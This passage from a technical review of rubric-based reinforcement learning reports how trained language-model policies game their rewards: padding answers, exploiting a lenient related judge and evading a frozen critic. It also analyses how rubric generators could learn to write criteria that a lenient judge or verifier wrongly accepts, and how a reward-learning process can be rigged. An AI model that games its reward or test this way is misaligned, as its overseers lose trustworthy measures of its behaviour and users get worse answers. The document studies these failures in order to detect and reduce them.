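| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
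| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Changing only how the criteria combine into a score recovered a good part of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. Grouping isn't essential, though, since a single overall rating of the original checklist did as well as ProRubric, and slightly better with Qwen3-8B (47.6 against 45.8). This result agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that overall ratings worked better than weighted sums.

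The rubric's incompleteness also contributes to the low appropriateness scores. Under the weighted sum, adding one criterion about answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the person raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the added criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria test. With both the added criterion and ProRubric, appropriateness was 43.1, still well below the untrained model's score.

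The main runs had no KL penalty. With a KL coefficient (β) of 0.04, even the weighted sum kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. ProRubric with β at 0.01 scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, which looks like a better compromise than any row in the table. Supervised training on RubricHub's example answers did better still in medicine, scoring 66.3 for appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, the 8-billion-parameter model trained this way lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond.

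The researchers exposed the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, and deleting the key advice removed only 0.9. Under ProRubric, naming an item added 2.2 points and deleting the advice removed 2.2. A developer could run the same test on a generator's rubrics before training a policy on them.

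### Judges held out from training

How much hacking an evaluation detects depends heavily on its judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also scored the policies with Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge. The changes after training on the weighted sum were:

| | Doubao-lite | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +17.7 | +5.5 |
| Appropriateness | −8.2 | −28.1 |

The gain was three times as large under the related judge, and the loss was less than a third as large. Of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as failed, the related judge passed 27.5% before training and 44% to 46% after. The policy had evidently moved towards answers that this family of judges accepts too easily.

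Two judges from other model families, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compared whole answers without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% respectively of the pairs with a clear winner. They disagreed in science, where GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of such pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighted those qualities differently. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained policy.

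A general benchmark may miss the damage. In CHERRL, the HealthBench policies trained with the word and blessing biases did about as well on Arena-Hard as the policy trained without a bias, although both had got worse at medical questions. Developers therefore need held-out judges that also assess the task the policy trained on, and human judgements where those judges disagree.

### Errors among the best answers

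Researchers studied this pattern in reward models before rubrics became common. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* drew attention to reward over-optimisation, in which true quality rises with the reward at first, then falls as optimisation continues. Later work also found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods. Combining several reward models reduced it but did not eliminate it, so averaging several rubrics, as EvoRubrics does, may not eliminate it either.

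Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why some scoring errors matter far more than others. They assume that the starting policy's answers have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward gives out the same set of scores but may assign them to the wrong answers. The trained policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score ÷ β). With β at 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 gains 148 times as much as one with a score of 0.5. The average true value after training is then

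average value = ∫ v(u) × exp(u ÷ β) du ÷ ∫ exp(u ÷ β) du

Here v(u) is the true value of the answer that receives score u, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The exponential puts nearly all the weight on the highest scores.

Suppose a reward ranks half of the answers in exactly the reverse order and the other half correctly. The formula gives these average values, starting from 0.50:

| β | All correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
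|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Reversing the reward's ranking of the worst half of answers does almost no harm. Doing the same to the best half looks fine at first, but it cancels nearly all the improvement as the penalty weakens and the policy moves further. Both rewards would score the same on an accuracy test that uses ordinary answers.

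The remedy is to write criteria that separate excellent answers from very good ones. The current policy rarely produces either, so Zhang and colleagues take answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric, compares the two top-scoring answers, and adds or changes criteria to capture the difference between them. It can then repeat this with the new top two. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

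They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics, which stayed fixed during training:

| Rubrics | Medical win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined on four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined on four excellent, varied pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% |

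The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the starting model. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and fell quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held up until late in training.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the win rates, so the HealthBench scores are better evidence. But presence criteria carry 76% of HealthBench's weight, by Mahmoud and colleagues' count, and a refinement such as "mentions urgent imaging" adds another presence criterion to the rubric. The gains could therefore come partly from longer answers. The refined rubrics were also far from accurate on pairs of strong answers, where accuracy matters most. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 48% to 49% of these pairs, up from 40%, with ties counted as errors.

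### What a trained generator changes

None of these four studies trains a generator. Mahmoud and colleagues propose updating the rubrics during training as a next step, and Zhang and colleagues finish refining theirs before training begins. The four studies' results still help predict what a trained generator might do.

The generator could stop rewarding a shortcut that has spread to every answer, because in DynamicRubric a criterion that all the answers meet earns the generator nothing. But removing the criterion doesn't remove the policy's habit. Suppose the judge accepts blessings as a sign of empathy, and every answer now contains one. A new criterion against blessings would fail every answer, so its scores would also have zero variance and the generator would earn nothing for writing it.

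The judge's mistakes can also raise the generator's reward. If none of eight answers explains the partial correction of bicarbonate but the judge wrongly passes four, the variance of the pass/fail scores is 0.25, the highest possible. An accurate judge would fail all eight, giving a variance of zero. With a weak judge, a generator trained this way could learn to write criteria that the judge applies unreliably, which are the most open to hacking.

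ProRubric's remedy also conflicts with this kind of reward. If each of four criteria has an independent 50% chance of being met, an answer meets all four only 6% of the time. The variance falls from 0.25 for each criterion to 0.06 for the group, so the generator would get more reward by splitting the group up. Combining too many criteria does have a drawback. When ProRubric put every criterion in one group, all the sampled answers received identical rewards on about two thirds of prompts.

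The timing of a generator's updates limits how much it can repair. In a set of retrained ProRubric baselines, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 updates and to 23.8 by update 300. EvoLM's policy phases also last 50 updates, so in a run like this one, most of the decline would happen before the generator could adapt.

Some results from systems that train a generator are encouraging. EvoLM's shift towards criteria that a small judge can check should reduce mistaken credit, and policies trained with EvoRubrics and DynamicRubric outperformed those trained on fixed rubrics. But these comparisons don't show whether the gains came from fewer loopholes or from better rubrics in general.

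RLCER provides the closest evidence on what the generator's reward should be based on. When that reward did not depend on known answers, the policy's rubric score rose, but the criteria became no better at identifying correct answers. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, a generator needs information from outside the judge to resist reward hacking.

A direct test could use CHERRL's planted biases. One policy would train on fixed rubrics, a second with a generator rewarded by the biased judge, and a third with a generator rewarded by a separate judge. Comparing when hacking begins in each run would show whether each generator delays or hastens it. A panel like Mahmoud and colleagues' could then measure mistaken credit throughout training and, without seeing any rubric, compare the final answers with the untrained policy's.

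## Generators that drift from the intended standard

A rubric generator, like a policy, can learn to exploit its reward during training. The damage is wider when the generator does it, because its rubrics shape what the policy learns on every prompt. How the generator fails depends on what its reward measures. Experiments have shown some of these failures, while others are only predictions from the reward formulas.

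### What a generator can gain from bad criteria

A developer could reward the generator with the policy's average rubric score. In the first toy case, training on either criterion alone brings that score to 0.94. A criterion that all three answers meet, such as "responds to the question", gives 1.00 before any training, so the generator would get a higher reward for writing that criterion. The policy would then learn nothing, and U would stay at 0.50. This is a prediction, because none of the systems covered so far rewards its generator this way. The closest observation is that the policy's rubric score rose when RLCER ran without its reward for valid criteria.

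A reward for spreading out the scores, like DynamicRubric's variance reward, allows arbitrary and even backward criteria. Ding and colleagues publish a rubric from EvoRubrics' training for a question about warning signs in severe throat swelling. It deducts 6 points for explaining clearly when to seek emergency care, and 7 for listing signs such as stridor (noisy breathing caused by a narrowed airway). It also deducts 5 points for avoiding medical terminology, so it contradicts itself. The generator, a small model, may have put minus signs in the wrong places, but the discrimination reward would not correct this because it ignores which answers score higher.

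*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of observations, from a different system than EvoRubrics. The generator in EvoRubric earns reward for criteria that separate the policy's answers and for agreement between rubrics. Normally, a frozen model also screens out invalid criteria, but Guan, Hu and colleagues trained one version without this verifier. Three annotators then checked the criteria each version stored for 20 medical prompts.

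| Share of stored criteria that were invalid | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the verifier | 12% | 24% | 33% | 39% |
| With the verifier | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

Of the 75 invalid criteria at the end of the run without the verifier, 30 conflicted with medical facts, 10 rewarded length and 10 demanded an irrelevant style. Another 15 only repeated existing criteria, which is less harmful. Separation and agreement did not keep the rubrics accurate, but the rise in invalid criteria doesn't prove that the generator learned to write worse ones. EvoRubric deletes a stored criterion once every answer satisfies it, so a false requirement that good answers keep failing could remain while sound criteria are deleted.

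EvoRubrics also has a version without expert rubrics, which rewards the generator for improvement under its own rubric. The policy revises each answer with the generated rubric in its prompt, and the judge scores both versions on that same rubric:

self-revision reward = average of (generated-rubric score of the revision − generated-rubric score of the original)

In the main version, the original answers' scores cancel out in GRPO, but here those answers are scored with each generated rubric. The generator is therefore rewarded for criteria that the original answers fail and revisions can easily satisfy.

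The four bicarbonate answers show how this might work. Each row below is a rubric with one criterion. Assume that one original answer ends with a summary, and that the revisions meet every criterion, except that one revision still doesn't explain the partial correction.

| Criterion | Originals that meet it | Revisions that meet it | Standard deviation | Self-revision reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
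| Applies the formula | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains the partial correction | 1 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Recommends the full 780 mEq | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ends with a summary | 1 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.18 |

With equal weights on the two rewards, the generator gets the highest reward for requiring a summary, and a higher reward for requiring the dangerous dose than for requiring the explanation. Under the original bicarbonate rubric, adding a summary would gain no points and switching to 780 mEq would lose points. This preference for trivial repairs is a prediction from the formula, since Ding and colleagues did not report which kinds of criteria this version came to favour.

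### EvoRubrics without expert rubrics

They did report the policy's performance. The policy is Qwen3-4B, which first had supervised training on answers from DeepSeek-R1. RaR-Medicine consists of medical questions with model-written rubrics. The second round of MT-Bench is a follow-up question. The FollowBench figure is the share of instructions for which an answer meets every constraint.

| | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, round 2 | FollowBench |
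|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.5% | 56.0% | 6.8 | 47.8% |
| After supervised training | 23.8% | 45.7% | 6.4 | 38.8% |
| Then fixed expert rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 4.0 | 32.5% |
| Or EvoRubrics without expert rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 4.8 | 34.5% |
| Or EvoRubrics with expert rubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.1 | 53.9% |

Without expert rubrics, EvoRubrics raised the HealthBench score by ten points over the fine-tuned starting model but lowered the other three scores. Training on fixed expert rubrics lowered the same three, two of them by more, so the losses are not specific to self-supervision and may not mean that the generator drifted towards a narrow standard of its own. Only the version that combined changing rubrics with an expert reference avoided the losses.

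Ding and colleagues' ablations are stronger evidence that the generator's reward was at fault. All five ablated versions, including the one with a frozen generator, scored at least 46% on RaR-Medicine and 45% on FollowBench. On these two tests, then, training the generator on rewards it could satisfy by itself produced a worse policy than not training it at all. The self-supervised version also did worse in the first round of MT-Bench, scoring 6.6 while the others scored at least 7.4. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

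This version has some external supervision, although Ding and colleagues describe it as having none. It uses DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, as well as the answers from DeepSeek-R1. Its prompts come from HealthBench, and the generator's instructions specify HealthBench's range of points and its five headings, such as accuracy and completeness. The generator therefore receives some of the benchmark's standard without any expert rubric, which may help explain why only the HealthBench score rose.

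The generator's own test results are mixed. On the labelled pairs in RubricBench, a judge using its rubrics was right 51.0% of the time, about the same as with the fine-tuned starting model's rubrics (50.7%). On the safety pairs, the judge was right 53.8% of the time with the generator's rubrics, compared with 28.8% with the untrained model's and 57.5% with the starting model's. Ding and colleagues interpret the generator's strength on safety as drift towards the safety concerns of medical data, but it probably inherited this strength from the starting model and lost a little of it.

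In another test, Ding and colleagues put generated rubrics in a model's prompt to guide its answers to HealthBench questions. The answers scored 24.7% with rubrics from the self-supervised generator, 26.1% with rubrics from the same generator before that training, and 27.9% with rubrics from the generator trained with expert rubrics. The 1.4-point gap between the first two is small for a single run. Still, one would expect this result if self-supervised training had taught the generator to write criteria that are easy to satisfy in a revision but of little use to a patient.

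### When the outer objective is a judge

Using an expert reference leaves the same problem one level up, because U may itself be a benchmark score or a judge's rating, and the generator can exploit errors in either.

One change to the first toy case can show this drift. Suppose the judge that measures U rates A and B correctly at 1 and 0.5 but rates C, a long and worthless answer, at 1.2. The generator again divides the weight between criterion 1, which A and B meet, and criterion 2, which B and C meet.

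| | Measured U | True U |
|---|---|---|
| After training, w = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After training, w = 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| After training, w = 0 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

At w = 0.5, the covariance between the judge's ratings and s′ is 0.212 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.04. With the true values it was 0.212, so the judge's error reverses the sign of the hypergradient. A generator that follows it will move all the weight to criterion 2, and the policy will learn to give answer C almost half the time. The judge's ratings never enter the policy's reward, but the judge's error still reaches the policy through criteria that another model wrote. A developer who inspected only the training reward would find nothing wrong.

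Real evaluations have errors of this kind. HealthBench emphasises criteria that require something to be present, so training a generator on it would favour criteria that make answers longer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge related to the training judge was more generous, and using such a judge for U would reward the generator for exploiting that generosity.

Chance errors also matter if the developer compares many generators. As calculated earlier, a U based on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.01. If someone measures 100 equally good generators and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 0.025 too high. Measuring U again on new prompts removes this bias, but the same judge will still overrate answer C, and only a different kind of measurement can expose that error.

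One advantage of the outer loop is that the generator has few chances to exploit weaknesses in the measurement of U when a developer measures it only a few dozen times. Substitutes that take less compute, such as the covariance reward, lose this protection because they score every rubric in every batch, which gives the generator as many chances as the policy has.

### Learning a reward while maximising it

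Researchers studied the more general problem before language models wrote rubrics. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, considered an agent that learns what its reward function is while already trying to maximise it. Such an agent may be able to influence what it learns. They call a learning process unriggable if, from any point in the agent's history,

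the average reward function that the agent will learn is the same for every policy it could follow

If the agent's behaviour can change that average, the process is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. The child accepts the first answer it gets. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, and it will ask its mother. Suppose asking her reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though becoming a banker without asking would earn 1 more under either standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable processes never lead an optimal agent to give up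 reward on every possible standard like this. Any riggable process can do so after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

They also trained agents on a small grid with money at one end, a stethoscope at the other and the parents to either side. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked, its reward was the average of the rewards for the two careers, so going straight for the money earned 10 ÷ 2, minus 0.1 for the step, or 4.9. Asking first would have earned less than 1. The agent learned to go for the money without asking, which earned −0.1 by the parents' standard.

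An unriggable process can still lead an agent to the wrong standard. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, whom the agent asks makes no difference on average. But suppose the mother's answer is the correct one. The trained agent asked the father because he was closer, and it earned 5.2 by the standard it learned but only 2.45 by the mother's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, calling a process uninfluenceable if the agent only discovers facts that its actions cannot change, such as what the mother already thinks.

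A rubric that adapts to the policy is riggable in this sense almost by design. In DynamicRubric, for example, different answers lead to different rubrics. Developers want this dependence, and it does harm only if training rewards the policy for steering the rubric. GRPO limits that reward when all the answers to a prompt share one rubric. An answer that leads to easier criteria raises every score in the group, and subtracting the mean removes the gain. An answer could still gain an advantage if it has an unusual feature that leads the generator to write a criterion favouring it.

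Armstrong and colleagues' other example applies to systems in which one model both answers and writes rubrics. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change what was written, but if the instruction refers to the envelope's contents an hour from now, the agent can write them itself. EvoLM and RACE reward the two roles separately, so the model gets no direct reward for writing itself an easy rubric, though RACE is still guided by its own earlier rubrics.

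Splitting the rewards may not be enough if there is also an outer learning loop. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will meet later, as when a content recommender changes its users' interests. Ordinary training may never credit the system for such changes. They found that adding an outer loop could expose the incentive, because it selects whichever version gets better results, even if those results come from easier data.

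The same could happen with rubrics. Suppose a developer trains ten pairs of policy and generator with different settings, keeps the pair with the highest rubric scores and repeats. This selection favours pairs in which the policy has made later rubrics easier, so the settings would gradually move towards producing such pairs, even though no single GRPO update rewards a policy for doing this. Choosing pairs by an independent U would remove this incentive, subject to the errors in U described above.

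Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the reward to what would have happened without the agent, such as the message someone would have put in the envelope if no one had switched the agent on. For rubrics, that means using criteria from a generator that has never been given the trained policy's answers. Such criteria can't drift, but they saturate as the policy improves. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A practical compromise is to keep part of the standard fixed and let the rest adapt.

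### EvoRubric's fixed base and frozen verifier

Guan and colleagues built EvoRubric on roughly this plan. Before training, the initial model writes between two and eight base criteria for each prompt, and these never change. A single model then learns to answer prompts and to write additional criteria. For each prompt:

1. The model writes eight answers.
2. It reads them along with the existing criteria and writes four sets of new ones.
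3. A frozen copy of the initial model, the meta-verifier, rejects new criteria that it considers false, unmeasurable, redundant, trivial, or biased towards length or an irrelevant style.
4. A separate frozen judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scores the answers on the criteria that remain.

The generator's reward adds the share of its criteria that pass the verifier, the share that separate the answers, and a consensus term, then subtracts penalties for writing too much. Consensus is the correlation between the scores from one set of criteria and the average scores from the other sets. The system takes new criteria from the set with the highest consensus and stores up to ten per prompt to use when it returns to that prompt.

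The policy's reward is its score on the base criteria plus its score on the adaptive criteria (stored and new), minus a penalty for answers longer than 4,096 tokens. Both scores range from −1 to 1, so the adaptive criteria can't completely outweigh the base criteria. Without a KL penalty, the base criteria matter more for keeping the policy close to the intended standard.

Guan and colleagues trained separate policies for medicine, writing and science, three times each, and tested them on five benchmarks. The final judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to a different model family than the models used in training.

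| Source of the rubrics | Average with Qwen3-8B | Average with Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| Fixed base rubrics | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| Base rubrics plus new ones from an untrained generator | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| EvoRubric | 56.3 | 61.1 |

EvoRubric came first on every benchmark at both sizes. The evidence for this is better than for most of these systems because it includes repeated runs and an outside judge. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, EvoRubric scored 45.1, compared with 42.3 for a version in which GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria.

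Human annotators were less decisive. On 50 medical prompts, they preferred EvoRubric's answer 24 times and the answer from the policy trained with GPT-4.1's criteria 19 times, a difference that could easily be chance. They found EvoRubric's answers clearly more concise and relevant, about equally accurate, and somewhat less complete. The greater concision does at least contrast with the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues observed after training on fixed rubrics.

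Removing parts of the system gave these scores with the 8-billion-parameter model. LLMEval-Med is a Chinese medical benchmark.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Full EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| Without the verifier | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| Without training the generator | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| Without consensus | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| Without the reward for separation | 38.9 | 51.1 |

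Removing the verifier lowered the HealthBench score by only 2 points, the smallest drop from any change in the table. It lowered the LLMEval-Med score by 6 points, leaving the policy with a lower score than the untrained model. A developer who used HealthBench as U might well have dropped the verifier to save computation, although nearly two in five stored criteria were invalid by the end.

The verifier agreed with the human annotators only 78.5% of the time, and it has only the knowledge the model had before training. If the initial model would wrongly recommend giving the patient 780 mEq of bicarbonate at once, the verifier would probably accept a criterion requiring that dose, and the base criteria might require it too. The generator is also rewarded when the verifier accepts its criteria, so over a longer run it could learn which false criteria the verifier accepts. This may be why invalid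 criteria rose from 1% to 5% with the verifier in place, but old mistakes accumulating in the store could also explain the rise.

Consensus can't correct a shared mistake and may entrench it. Suppose three of the four sets of criteria favour answers A and D, which recommend 780 mEq, while the fourth set, which is correct, favours B and C. Each of the three has a correlation of 1 with the average of its peers, and the correct set has a correlation of −1. EvoRubric only uses sets with a correlation above 0.2, so it would discard the correct one. All four sets come from the same model, which makes a shared mistake more likely than among independent experts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't establish correctness.

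Checking criteria one at a time also doesn't reveal what is missing. A rubric could contain ten valid criteria about storing insulin and none about the dose. The annotators measured the share of stored criteria that were valid, distinct from each other and new compared with the base rubric. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this share fell from 89% after the first epoch to 75% after the fourth. Most of the stored criteria were still useful, but they became less varied even with the verifier in place.

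### RLAC's critic and external validator

EvoRubric's verifier checks whether a criterion is sound, but a model still decides whether an answer meets it. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an external validator for that decision. A critic, which acts as the rubric generator, reads the policy's answer and names the one fault it rates most likely. The validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If not, the rewards are reversed.

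The reasoning starts from tasks in which a good answer has to meet every criterion. Such an answer is only as good as its worst verdict, so a critic that could always find the worst one would make checking the rest unnecessary. The training problem is

maximise over policies, minimise over critics: probability that the answer passes the critic's check

Unlike EvoRubrics, this setup is strictly adversarial, since one model's gain is the other's loss. In practice, both models train with DPO on pairs of successful and unsuccessful outputs.

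Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies. The critic flags a claim as false, and the validator checks it against Wikipedia. To stop the critic from inventing false claims, the validator first confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cites. The critic needed training to be useful. One biography said that the scholar Amina Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The untrained critic disputed that she was a prominent scholar in the United States, while the trained critic objected that the prayer took place in a church hall.

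RLAC raised the share of correct claims in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checks every claim reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. In three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, RLAC averaged 83.1% and the exhaustive method averaged 79.3%.

The ablations, also with the smaller model, separate the critic from the validator:

| Training | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct |
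|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic, real verdicts | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic, real verdicts | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training, so competition between the models alone did not improve it. EvoRubrics' self-supervised training did produce a gain on HealthBench, but the judge there still gave meaningful verdicts on each criterion.

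The frozen critic gave the highest share of correct claims, partly because the policy made fewer claims. If that share were U, the outer loop would choose the frozen critic, even though the policy trained with it wrote biographies containing fewer correct facts than those of the untrained model. Wu and colleagues treat the higher share as a superficial gain. A reader who cares most about avoiding false claims might disagree, since the frozen critic also led to the fewest of them. The choice depends on whether the developer wants more correct facts or fewer false claims, and the share of correct claims alone doesn't show this trade-off.

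The policy also learned to evade the frozen critic. Late in training, about 80% of the claims it disputed were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where the critic proposes a test input and the validator compares the policy's program with a reference solution. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% over training, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The final scores on HumanEval, a standard coding test, differed by only two problems out of 164 (93.3% against 92.1%). Across all the coding tests, RLAC raised one model's average from 50.8 to 53.2 and another's from 55.1 to 56.6, slightly ahead of the alternatives.

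RLAC's validator can catch faults that the critic invents, but not omissions in the policy's output. A biography of a chemist that leaves out her most important discovery contains no false claim for the critic to dispute. The reward also does not depend on how serious a fault is, so a wrong middle name lowers it as much as a wrong cause of death. In programming, the validator is only as reliable as the reference solution. Another model wrote that solution and may have misread an ambiguous task.

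Open-ended answers pose a harder problem than biographies, where every claim should be true and any real fault is worth fixing. If the critic could propose any criterion, it could fault an answer about bicarbonate for lacking a closing summary it doesn't need. The validator would confirm that the summary is missing, the critic would earn its reward, and the policy would learn to add one. Preventing this requires a separate check, such as EvoRubric's verifier, on whether the criterion belongs in the rubric.

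Most open-ended tasks also have no equivalent of Wikipedia or a reference program, so the validator would have to be a language-model judge. Random errors in its verdicts would mainly weaken the training signal, but systematic errors would be worse because the critic earns reward whenever the judge wrongly confirms a fault. The critic could learn to raise objections the judge accepts too readily, and the policy would then learn to correct faults that weren't in its answers.

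## Adapting rubrics without training the generator

A generator whose parameters stay fixed can't learn to exploit its reward. Developers can still change its rubrics while the policy trains, by prompting a model to revise them or using a formula to adjust their weights. Four systems work this way, and their results help show how much of the benefit of changing rubrics depends on training the generator.

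### Changing only the weights

POW3R, introduced in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), makes the smallest changes. It keeps every criterion as people wrote it and adjusts only how much each one counts in the policy's reward. Evaluation still uses the original weights.

They first measured how many criteria distinguish between an untrained policy's answers. Across two models and two datasets, 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every sampled answer, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. The weights humans assigned did not reliably indicate which criteria would distinguish between answers, since all the answers got the same result on about half of the most heavily weighted criteria.

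After each pass through the training prompts, POW3R calculates a target for each criterion:

target = 0.5 + 0.5 × (standard deviation of its verdicts ÷ average for its category), limited to between 0.67 and 1.5

POW3R multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor that starts at 1 and moves a fifth of the way to its target after each pass. It then rescales the weights so that every category of criteria, such as accuracy or completeness, counts equally.

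This example uses the bicarbonate rubric with the fault worded as something to avoid, and treats its four criteria as one category. If the factors reach their targets, the weights change from 5, 5, 4 and 1 to 3.4, 6.4, 4.7 and 1.3. The weight on applying the formula falls because all four answers apply it. The standard deviation of the scores rises by 19%, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels most of the change. Answer B's advantage rises only from 0.47 to 0.50, and C's falls from 1.41 to 1.39.

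The loss is therefore smaller than Tyagi and colleagues suggest when they report that fixed weights direct about half of the "training pressure" to criteria that can't teach the policy. Reweighting has more effect on the balance between categories. If only one in ten of a category's criteria varies, that category has little influence under fixed weights and more under POW3R.

Here are the scores on 500 difficult HealthBench cases, averaged over three training runs:

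| Policy | Untrained | Fixed weights | Fixed, categories equal | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0% | 29.6% | 30.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8% | 29.9% | 30.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 28.1% |

Balancing the categories accounts for roughly half of the improvement over fixed weights. On a second dataset, which consists of questions about images, POW3R beat the balanced version by 0.9 to 1.2 points.

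Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached the same scores on the image questions in 2.5 to 4 times fewer updates, but reweighting is unlikely to be the reason. Under their published batch settings, each update uses at most 32 prompts, so the first pass through the 8,000 training prompts would take at least 250 updates. Until that pass is complete, every factor is 1 and POW3R's reward is identical to the balanced one. Yet POW3R was ahead by update 83 and had passed every threshold in the comparison by update 249. Reweighting therefore can't explain the early lead unless the actual settings differed from the published ones.

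POW3R's final gain was similar in an outside test. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, and POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than fixed weights. DIVA, which weights criteria by how much their scores vary, did slightly worse than fixed weights. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers were testing a rival method that scored 0.8 points above POW3R.

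POW3R reuses verdicts the judge has already given, so it adds no judge calls. Yazdani and colleagues reduce the number of calls by predicting which criteria will be most informative for the current answers and judging only those. Judging half the criteria this way gave about the same final score as judging all of them under fixed weights. On two datasets, it also shortened each policy update by roughly a quarter compared with using their method on the full rubric.

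### Replacing criteria that every answer satisfies

POW3R can't add a requirement that the original rubric lacks. RARE can, but only by replacing a criterion on which all eight sampled answers get full marks. GPT-5.4 reads the answers and writes a new criterion based on a difference between them that the rest of the rubric doesn't capture. The judge scores the same eight answers on the new criterion, and the policy immediately trains on the revised scores. Each new criterion has the same maximum score as the one it replaces, so repeated replacements can't gradually outweigh the other criteria. RARE keeps criteria that every answer fails, since the policy may still learn to meet them.

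*RARE* tests this on scripts for short videos. In one example, all eight scripts got full marks on a criterion for including the requested elements. The criterion that replaced it was whether events had a coherent cause. Under the new criterion, a script that described its ghost as a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained scored zero.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the trained scores below are averages over four runs:

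| Rubric during training | Script quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.7 |
| Fixed for each prompt | 72.0 |
| RLER | 70.4 |
| RARE, replacements reward good qualities | 74.0 |
| RARE, replacements of both kinds | 74.6 |
| RARE, replacements penalise flaws | 75.8 |

RLER is an earlier method that keeps the original criteria and adds new ones, retaining up to five whose scores vary most. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria for both methods, and the same judge applied them. The 5.4-point gap between RLER and the best version of RARE must therefore come from the rules for changing the rubric rather than the strength of the model writing it. RARE's developers adapted RLER to this task themselves, and RLER's original developers might have made it perform better.

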